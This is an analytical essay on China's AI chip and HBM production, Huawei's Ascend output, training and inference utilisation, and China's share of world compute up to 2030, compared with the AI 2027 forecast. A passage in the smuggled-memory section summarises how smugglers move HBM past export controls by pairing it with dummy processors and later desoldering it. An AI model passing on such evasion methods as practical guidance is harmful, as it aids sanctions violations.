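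CXMT could make far more HBM if it gave up more of its ordinary memory production. Patel and colleagues thought less than half of its wafers would be enough for tens of millions of stacks a year. But in 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its production lines. It could still buy machines for making the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and Chinese packaging firms such as JCET were preparing to do some of the stacking. US rules restrict the best stacking machines, but older ones can do the job more slowly.

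The boom in memory prices gives CXMT another reason to hold back on HBM. KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* reports that prices have risen by hundreds of percent or more in a year. A company that can sell nearly all the ordinary DRAM on a wafer at those prices gives up a lot of revenue by making HBM and discarding three-quarters of it. CXMT is probably making HBM partly because of government pressure. DIGITIMES describes heavy political expectations on the company, which has received money from the state's semiconductor fund.

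### Two million stacks or seven million

Other forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling, expected about 7 million. The table shows what each forecast would mean for Huawei if it received 75% of the stacks, used four in each 950DT and lost a fifth of the packages.

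| Forecast | Stacks | 950DTs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (implied, including XMC) | about 1.5 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Grunewald | 7 million | 1,050,000 | 525,000 |

If Grunewald is right, Huawei could make more chips with Chinese HBM than with all its foreign HBM, so losing the stockpile would hardly matter. But if Patel and colleagues are right, Chinese HBM would replace less than half of the compute that the stockpile supports in 2026.

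Yield alone can't explain the difference between the two forecasts. A hundred thousand wafers could produce at most 6.5 million stacks, even if every die and every layer worked. At steady growth, CXMT would start about 210,000 wafers in 2026, and making 7 million stacks from all of them would still require a yield of about 50%. Grunewald's figure would be easier to reach if CXMT used more wafers. Digital Today reports a plan to switch 60,000 wafers a month, or 20% of CXMT's capacity, to HBM3, which is twice the rate in Epoch AI's forecast. But that was a target, and CXMT has been slow to reach mass production.

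### CXMT's progress by the end of 2026

In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The HBM3 project then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean press, says CXMT planned to start with eight-layer stacks and begin making twelve-layer ones in 2027.

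CXMT began making HBM3E sooner than expected. On August 31, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) said that the company was producing small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products that year. In late October, one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, so the earlier output may have been mostly samples.

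In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield. It is going ahead with HBM3E despite the poor yields because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

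Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM from an unnamed source. This HBM could come from CXMT or XMC, in which case Chinese production is larger than it looks, or it could be foreign memory under a Huawei label. If Huawei finished none of the 240,000 chips in 2026, its output for the year would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e. A delay would matter more for 2027, when Huawei will need Chinese HBM to replace the stockpile.

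### Smuggled memory

US rules ban the export of HBM on its own to China, but whether they ban a package of processor and memory depends on the processor's speed. Smugglers have exploited this by attaching HBM to useless processors. Patel and colleagues described an early version in which two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that carried Samsung HBM. They thought this trade had stopped after they exposed it in 2025.

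Smugglers were using a similar method in late 2026, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises how it works. A smuggler's own design firm makes processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

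The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, so it can't show how much memory gets through. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules.

Prices suggest that supply is very tight. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for about $20,000.

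The price rise also means that Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, may be too high. Epoch AI assumed that CoAsia and Faraday's revenue above normal levels came from smuggled memory, and divided it by $15 per gigabyte. That puts a 24-gigabyte stack at $360, which fits the broker's price for 2025. If the two companies charged ten times as much in 2026, the same revenue would represent a tenth of the memory, enough for 8,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. Distributors probably charge much less than brokers in Shenzhen, so the correction is likely to be smaller.

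Huawei still seems to be relying on foreign memory for its next flagship. It has reportedly told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Each 960DT has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight 36-gigabyte stacks, so the memory for 100,000 of them would cost $3.2 billion at the broker's price, before any losses in assembly. If the report is right, Huawei doesn't expect CXMT to supply enough suitable HBM in early 2027.

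### Output in 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e of chips in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is about eight times the 120,000 H100e it estimates Chinese HBM can support in 2026, but only slightly more than its estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output using all types of memory.

Huawei would have about six times as many HBM wafers for its chips in 2028 as in 2026. Newer chips use more memory for the same arithmetic, which slows the growth in compute. The 960DT has twice the 8-bit speed of the 950DT but three times the memory, so each gigabyte supports a third less compute. If most of the 2028 chips are 960DTs, Epoch AI's forecast requires CXMT to roughly double the usable memory it gets from each wafer. Its yield would have to rise from about 22% to between 40 and 45%, still well below SK Hynix's current level.

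A yield halfway between those levels would give Huawei enough Chinese HBM in 2027 for chips totaling roughly 400,000 to 600,000 H100e, depending on how much memory it puts in each one. These would slightly more than replace the 910Cs, totaling 330,000 H100e, that use up the stockpile in 2026. Huawei's total output would grow only modestly, unless it made more chips with slower memory or smugglers brought in much more HBM.

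The 950PR is the last chip with slow memory on Huawei's published roadmap, but the company could change that. Better software might also reduce how often models fetch data, which would make cheaper memory more useful. Huawei could instead put less HBM beside each logic die, as Nvidia may do to cope with its own shortage, but this would use more of SMIC's wafers for each gigabyte of memory.

Smuggling HBM could add a lot of compute but would be expensive. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, smugglers supply Huawei with ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories do, raising Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte. Smuggling only as much as Chinese factories supply would add about 1 million H100e and cost a little over $4 billion at $15 a gigabyte, or more than $30 billion at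 the broker's price.

### The optimistic case for 2030

New factories should ease the shortage towards the end of the decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, CXMT is building one that should reach volume production in 2027, and YMTC, which has mainly made flash storage, plans to use about half of a new factory in Wuhan for DRAM. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could use ten times as many wafers for HBM by 2030 as at the end of 2026.

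In its most optimistic calculation, Epoch AI assumes that all Chinese companies together will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Other estimates put China's total capacity at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would lower Huawei's output to 8 to 13 million H100e if everything else stayed the same.

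Monthly HBM wafer capacity would grow about 5.5-fold in the two years after 2028, which explains only part of the forecast jump from 1 million H100e in 2028. Most of the remaining growth, about threefold, comes from the Ascend 980, which Epoch AI assumes will be four times as fast as the 960 but have only a third more memory. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications, so this part of the forecast is a guess.

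SMIC might also be unable to supply enough logic dies. At about 4 H100e per chip, 12 to 18 million H100e would take 3 to 4.5 million 980s. If Huawei has to get most of the extra speed from more silicon, each chip would need about 5,300 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in a 950. At the range of yields assumed earlier for the 950's dies, SMIC would then need between 45,000 and 125,000 wafers a month for these chips alone. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's entire advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027.

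## What Chinese chips deliver in real training and use

In AI 2027, China has to rely on older technology that is "harder to work with". According to a footnote, China needs more chips to do the same work, it has several kinds that are difficult to connect, and its non-Nvidia chips lack Nvidia's software, so training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. The evidence up to December 2026 supports this for training, but much less for inference, where Chinese chips now do well.

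### Utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. For training, researchers usually define it as

utilisation = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak operations per second

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (a number the model learns), plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition when the model reads the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

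The guide recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%. Slow memory is one reason chips fall short. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a chip waiting for data can look busy while its utilisation drops. Networking also lowers utilisation. The guide estimates that exchanging results takes 10 to 15% of the time with only 64 chips, and that dividing a model into four stages on different chips can leave them idle for another 15 to 25%. Software determines how much of this waiting overlaps with useful work. Breakdowns also matter more in larger clusters, since one failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

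### Published figures

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | More than 50,000 Chinese chips, probably 910Bs | About 18% (calculated below) |
| Beam | Nvidia B300s | 21%, or 18% including restarts |
| Large recommendation model (200 million parameters) | Ascend 910Bs | 39% |
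| Tiny recommendation model (170,000 parameters) | Ascend 910Bs | 0.43% |

The two recommendation models, from *TurboGR* (2026), ran on the same type of chip, so utilisation depends heavily on the workload. The 30% figure comes from Huawei's own *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), and Huawei reached it through a long effort to fit the model to the hardware.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has not published LongCat-2.0's utilisation, but it can be estimated from the company's other figures. The cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day, and the model has about 48 billion active parameters, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. That comes to 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day, or about 67 trillion a second for each of 50,000 chips. A 910B chip's 16-bit peak is 376 trillion operations a second, so utilisation was about 18%.

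Meituan did not name the chip. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that it was an Ascend. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) infers that it was a 910B or something similar, because Meituan said each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. The 910B has 64 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Nvidia's chips don't always reach 40%. Its figure of 21% is barely higher than the estimate for LongCat-2.0, but 21% of a B300's 16-bit peak is about 470 trillion operations a second, seven times what each of Meituan's chips achieved. Fast chips are also harder to keep busy. A B300 can do about 280 16-bit operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with about 235 for a 910B, so the B300 runs short of data sooner.

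Small differences between these percentages mean little because researchers do not all use the same peak speed. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which covers training on Huawei's 910C systems, implies a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second per die, while other specifications imply 376 trillion. A run that scores 30% with the higher figure would score 32% with the lower one.

### Many weaker chips in one system

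Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of the Atlas 900 supernode, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks with fast optical links. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables. The link speeds below are from Epoch AI, and the H100e totals are based on the chips' rated speeds.

| System | Chips | H100e | Link speed per chip | Availability |
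|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | about 180 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 300 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 4,100 | 1.0 TB/s | Planned for late 2026 |

The CloudMatrix 384 has more computing power than Nvidia's rack and about twice the total memory bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's rack does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt.

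In both the NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all the chips are sending at once. Huawei's 8,192-chip system cannot do this. It has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several switches and shares the links between them with traffic from thousands of other chips.

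The 1.0 TB/s for this system is only how fast each chip can send data into the network. If all 1,024 chips in a pod sent data to other pods at once, the links leaving the pod would need to carry 1,024 TB/s. If those links could carry only a quarter of that, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s. Huawei has not published their actual capacity.

Network speed drops more sharply in Nvidia's system than in Huawei's, from 0.9 to 0.1 TB/s per chip, when traffic leaves the rack. For a job that needs thousands of chips, even a congested Huawei system might be faster than that. But it would take about 360 Ascend 950s to match the computing power of 72 Blackwells, so Nvidia's customers can keep more of their traffic inside the fast part of the network.

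Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's approach fairly well. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores less, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny. The software still has to keep the heaviest traffic local, and a system with thousands of optical connections has many more parts that can fail.

### The CloudMatrix criticism of the compute forecast

An early objection to AI 2027 came from a reader who complained that the production section of its compute forecast almost completely ignored China, and that Huawei's CloudMatrix system showed why this was a mistake. Another participant thought the system filled an important gap, since fast inference for large reasoning models needs many closely connected chips, but pointed out that China still could not make the parts.

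Dean replied that the forecast did estimate China's compute from domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases, and still found it well behind in 2027. CloudMatrix did not change this, because it was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware available to American companies, which were also investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies.

The critic was right that Dean's production forecast doesn't treat Chinese factories separately, but doing so would hardly have changed the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in 2025, about 5% of the 11 million that Dean expected the world to produce. Much of Huawei's output also depended on foreign logic dies and memory.

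Dean's cost figure seems to overstate how much arithmetic Huawei's chips provide per dollar and understate how much memory bandwidth they provide. Assuming prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI finds that the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The critic's argument about usefulness was stronger than the one about quantity, because Huawei's large systems have turned out to be good at serving models.

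### Training on Chinese chips

More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in Blablová and Rahman's data for 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线.

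DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of the weakness of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found CANN unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes.

Reports conflict on how much DeepSeek used Ascends to train V4, which it released in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on them. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters, Huawei claimed only that V4-Flash, the smaller version, was partly trained on its chips. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and adapted it to Ascends for inference.

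These accounts may all be compatible, because "training" covers very different kinds of work. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and all the chips have to stay in step for weeks. Post-training improves the model afterwards. It often consists largely of having many separate copies of the model write answers and then scoring them, so it resembles inference. DeepSeek could have used Ascends for post-training and Nvidia chips for the rest. In June, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

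LongCat-2.0, released later that month, is much stronger evidence. Meituan pre-trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, using more than 35 trillion tokens in just over a month, and reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version. Memory was the main bottleneck, according to TechRadar. Meituan had been working on Chinese chips since 2023 and had to write many basic routines that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. Baidu has also trained models on Chinese chips, including ERNIE 5.1 on its own Kunlun processors.

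LongCat-2.0 shows that a large Chinese cluster can finish a long training run, but the run was fairly small by the standards of AI 2027. Cunningham estimates that it took about 10²⁵ operations. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 took 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. At the speed it reached for LongCat-2.0, Meituan's cluster would need more than nine years to train that model. Finishing in 150 days would take about 23 such clusters, or more than a million chips.

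DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again in 2027, using the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for V5 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). The claim comes from unnamed industry sources cited by STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The attempt would be a good test of whether DeepSeek and Huawei have fixed the problems that stopped R2.

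### Serving models to users

Chinese chips handle inference more easily than training. Each copy of a model runs on far fewer chips than a training run uses, so a failure affects fewer chips. Inference speed also often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and a 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as an H100. DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. That is below the chip's rated 0.77 H100e but well above the 0.38 that a comparison in 8-bit arithmetic would give.

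Inference software for Chinese chips has improved quickly. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them properly from the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei's CANN could do so for V4 as well, while AMD's software produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. It also reports that DeepSeek has served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips since the release. According to TrendForce, Cambricon had a working version at launch too.

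On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, along with figures from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of them got their first token of output within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is fast, partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. The figures do not include the number of requests each chip handled at once, which is needed to judge whether the service is cheap to run.

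Experts disagree about how far CANN has come. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. Shan and Patel's evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek, which has some of the best chip programmers in China and has been writing its own tools for Ascends. An ordinary company would probably have a harder time. The Ascend 950 should help, because its hardware supports CUDA's way of organising calculations.

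In Cunningham's comparison of Nvidia's GB300 with the Ascend 950DT, the ratio between the two chips depends heavily on the type of work. The last column converts the ratios to H100e, assuming each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e.

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 chip | Implied H100e per 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | (not applicable) |
| Peak arithmetic | about 5 | 0.5 |
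| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 | 0.25 to 0.31 |

The inference and training rows are modeled estimates, not results from side-by-side tests of the two chips. The training row may underrate Huawei's chip, because it implies that Nvidia's chips lose much less of their peak speed, and Beam's 21% shows that this is not always true. Still, the normal H100e rating of 0.5 probably overstates the Huawei chip's value for training and understates it for inference.

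If Chinese-designed chips do only half as much training work as their ratings suggest, and all other chips perform as rated, the share of world compute inside China at the end of 2025 falls from 9% to 7% for training.

For inference, bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic throughput. By bandwidth, all the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would equal about 1.15 million H100s, compared with 880,000 by arithmetic throughput. Huawei's output would then be between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's instead of just under 4%. The gap remains large partly because Nvidia makes far more chips.

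### Could a stolen model fix the software?

In AI 2027, China uses the stolen Agent-2 model to improve its training software. The scenario's footnote treats low utilisation as a problem solved mostly by effort and testing, which an AI system can supply in large amounts. Within about a month, Chinese utilisation is only slightly below US utilisation.

AMD's experience with DeepSeek V4 shows that software can improve that fast. Shan and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold speedup of the model on AMD's MI355X chip in about its first 26 days, almost entirely because engineers replaced slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the chip. AI systems can already do some of this work on Huawei's Ascend chips. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software developed by AI, including versions that trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on Ascends.

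But AMD started from software that barely worked, and its engineers were speeding up inference for one model. Meituan's work on training is a closer comparison. Meituan increased utilisation 1.5-fold and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, but this was part of an effort that began in 2023. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips have been running together for days, so engineers need time on the full cluster to find them, however quickly an AI system can write code.

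Software also can't speed up the links between chips or add memory. In the scenario, China has to combine several kinds of chip, but Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on chips from several makers. It is easier to use each kind for a different task, such as Ascends for inference and Nvidia chips for pre-training.

A month therefore seems plausible for inference but too short for large-scale training. A delay would affect the scenario moderately. If Ascend chips made up half of the Centralized Development Zone's rated compute but delivered only half their rated performance, the zone would lose a quarter of its effective compute, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent in early 2027 would grow from 2:1 to about 2.7:1.

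## China's share of new compute from 2026 to 2030

At the end of 2025, about 9% of the world's AI compute was inside China, or 14% including rented chips. Since then China has added roughly as many H100e as *AI 2027* forecast, but the rest of the world has added far more.

### The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 to mid-2026

The table compares the scenario's footnote with the best available estimate for each source.

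| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Best estimate (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascends | 800,000 (2 million chips) | 705,000 (1.15 million chips) | −95,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | not listed | about 180,000 | +180,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 (120,000 chips) | about 480,000 (280,000 chips) | +30,000 |
| Legal imports | 250,000 (1 million chips) | close to zero | −250,000 |
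| Total | 1,500,000 | about 1,365,000 | −135,000 |

AI 2027's total is only about 10% too high, although its chip count for every source is well off. Huawei made far fewer Ascends than forecast, but each counts for about 0.6 H100e instead of 0.4. Smugglers probably brought in more than twice as many chips as forecast, but many were older models, so they averaged 1.7 H100e each instead of 3.75. The largest error is the missing legal imports, but chips from smaller Chinese designers, which the footnote leaves out, make up for most of it.

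The figure for those smaller designers is rough. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei made about 800,000 of them. ChinaTalk lists nine other designers that had sold about 1.2 million chips in total, including 470,000 from Alibaba's T-Head. Those chips are equivalent to 204,000 H100e, or 0.17 each. At that rate, the 850,000 chips from companies other than Huawei in 2025 come to about 145,000 H100e. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made compute at 80%, which leaves about 220,000 H100e for everyone else. The table uses half of each year's figure.

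The smuggling figure is even weaker, because it assumes that smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's range for that year is so wide that China's total for the twelve months could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 million. The close match with the forecast may be partly luck.

### World output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Dean expected the whole world to produce 25 million H100 equivalents that year.

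Estimating the world total, which includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others, requires an assumption about Nvidia's market share. Dean put it at about 60% in 2023 and 2024. If that still holds, the world will add 38 million H100e in 2026. Growth rates give a slightly lower figure of 33 million, which is 2.5 times the roughly 13 million added in 2025. The calculations below use 35 million, which would bring the world's stock from 20 million to 55 million by the end of 2026. Dean forecast a stock of 40 million, after removing worn-out chips.

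The largest risk to this estimate is a delay to Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in the second half of the year. If all 5.9 million chips were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, they would total just under 15 million H100e. The other 8 million H100e in the estimate depend on Rubin chips arriving on schedule.

These totals imply that the world had about 33 million H100e in mid-2026, assuming constant growth through the year. China had about 2.6 million inside its borders, made up of the 1.8 million from the end of 2025 plus half a year of Chinese production and smuggling. That is about 8% of the world's compute, compared with 12% in *AI 2027*. China's stock was 13% smaller than the scenario's 3 million, while the world's was about 24% larger than Dean's forecast implies. Most of the gap is therefore due to the forecast underestimating compute outside China. If the world total had matched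 the forecast, China's 2.6 million would have been almost 10%.

### China's additions in 2026

No one has published a full count of China's new chips for 2026, but the estimates for each source can be added up.

| Source | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 470,000 | 880,000 | 1,285,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 120,000 | 220,000 | 320,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 190,000 | 480,000 | 1,290,000 |
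| Legally imported H200s | 65,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 845,000 | 1,670,000 | 3,015,000 |
| Share of the world's 35 million | 2.4% | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The assumptions are as follows:

- **Huawei:** The middle case is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. The low case uses the 800,000 chips implied by Bloomberg's report of up to 1.6 million dies. The high case keeps Epoch AI's mix but raises Chinese HBM output to the 7 million stacks that Erich Grunewald expected.
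- **Other designers:** They make one H100e for every four from Huawei in all three cases.
- **Smuggling:** The three figures are the low end, median and high end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, carried over unchanged.
- **H200s:** The range comes from Nvidia's Chinese revenue and the prices assumed earlier. It leaves out the 600,000 or so H200s in Hong Kong.

Huawei's expected revenue gives some support to the low case. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, much less than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. At an average of $15,000, $12 billion would pay for only 800,000 chips. But half of the chips in Epoch AI's total are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory and presumably cost less, and Huawei may not count chips it installs in its own data centres as sales. Given the revenue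 figure, 1.5 million is still plausible but seems to be in the upper half of the range rather than the middle.

### Has China's share fallen below 12%?

In the middle case, chips inside China would total about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, up from 1.8 million at the end of 2025. That would be 6.3% of the world's 55 million.

| | China's stock, end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Share of the world, end of 2026 |
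|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 3.5% |
| Middle | 1.8 million | 1.7 million | 6.3% |
| High | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 10.9% |

The low and high rows are extreme because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even in the high row, China reaches 12% only if the H200s waiting in Hong Kong also count. If the world added 30 million H100e instead of 35 million, China's share in the middle case would rise only slightly, to 6.9%.

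The answer is less clear when rented chips count as China's. Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, and there is no comparable estimate for the end of 2026. If they rented the same amount then, they could use 8% of the world's compute. They could use 10% if the rented amount doubled, and a little over 11% if it grew as fast as the world's stock. Staying at 12% would take about 3.1 million rented H100e, three times as many as at the end of 2025.

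Rentals probably grew a good deal before the US restricted them in November. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, thought Oracle's largest cluster for ByteDance might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, more than half of what ChinaTalk thought Chinese companies were renting in total at the end of 2025. The share including rentals is therefore probably between 9 and 11%.

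American developers have pulled further ahead. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have around four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e. OpenAI had roughly as much compute at the end of 2025 as there was inside China, and would have twice as much as there is inside China at the end of 2026.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

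Before the summer of 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The median is close to the size of one American site, the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Grunewald expected 60% of the compute to come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Ascends made in China. The remaining 15% would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through front companies. The forecast excluded rented chips because the Chinese companies would not own them.

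In 8-bit arithmetic a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the forecast comes to 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 from H200s. (Comparing the chips at their fastest speeds, 4-bit for the B300 and 8-bit for the H100, would give a figure almost three times as high.)

The assumption about H200s failed because Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, not because the US government blocked them. Nvidia's exports may well have exceeded 480,000, with about 600,000 in Hong Kong and perhaps 90,000 delivered to mainland customers. H200s make up about 5% of the middle case instead of 60%.

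The middle case is nevertheless twice as large as Grunewald's median on the 8-bit conversion, because it includes 880,000 H100e of Ascends, compared with 200,000 in Grunewald's. Nearly half of the 880,000 comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM. Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei, and may have overlooked a chip designed to avoid that shortage. The middle case's higher smuggling estimate accounts for most of the remaining difference.

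### Huawei and Nvidia up to 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Nvidia makes four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as fast. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates 4% for 2026, down from 5% in 2025, and expects 2% in 2027 even on its "very aggressive" assumptions about Huawei's production. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the US approved H200 sales that China's output would be only 1 to 2% of American production in 2026.

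Epoch AI's headline figure for Huawei's output in 2028 is about 1% of Nvidia's, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. The earlier figure of 4% also includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory, so the two aren't directly comparable. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%.

| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
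|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, by memory bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.2% |

The total advantage is the product of the first two rows. Chinese memory makers close most of the gap in HBM, but Nvidia gets much more compute out of each gigabyte as it moves to Rubin Ultra. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors matter almost as much as the memory shortage. Huawei's position in 2028 is about three times better when measured by bandwidth instead of compute.

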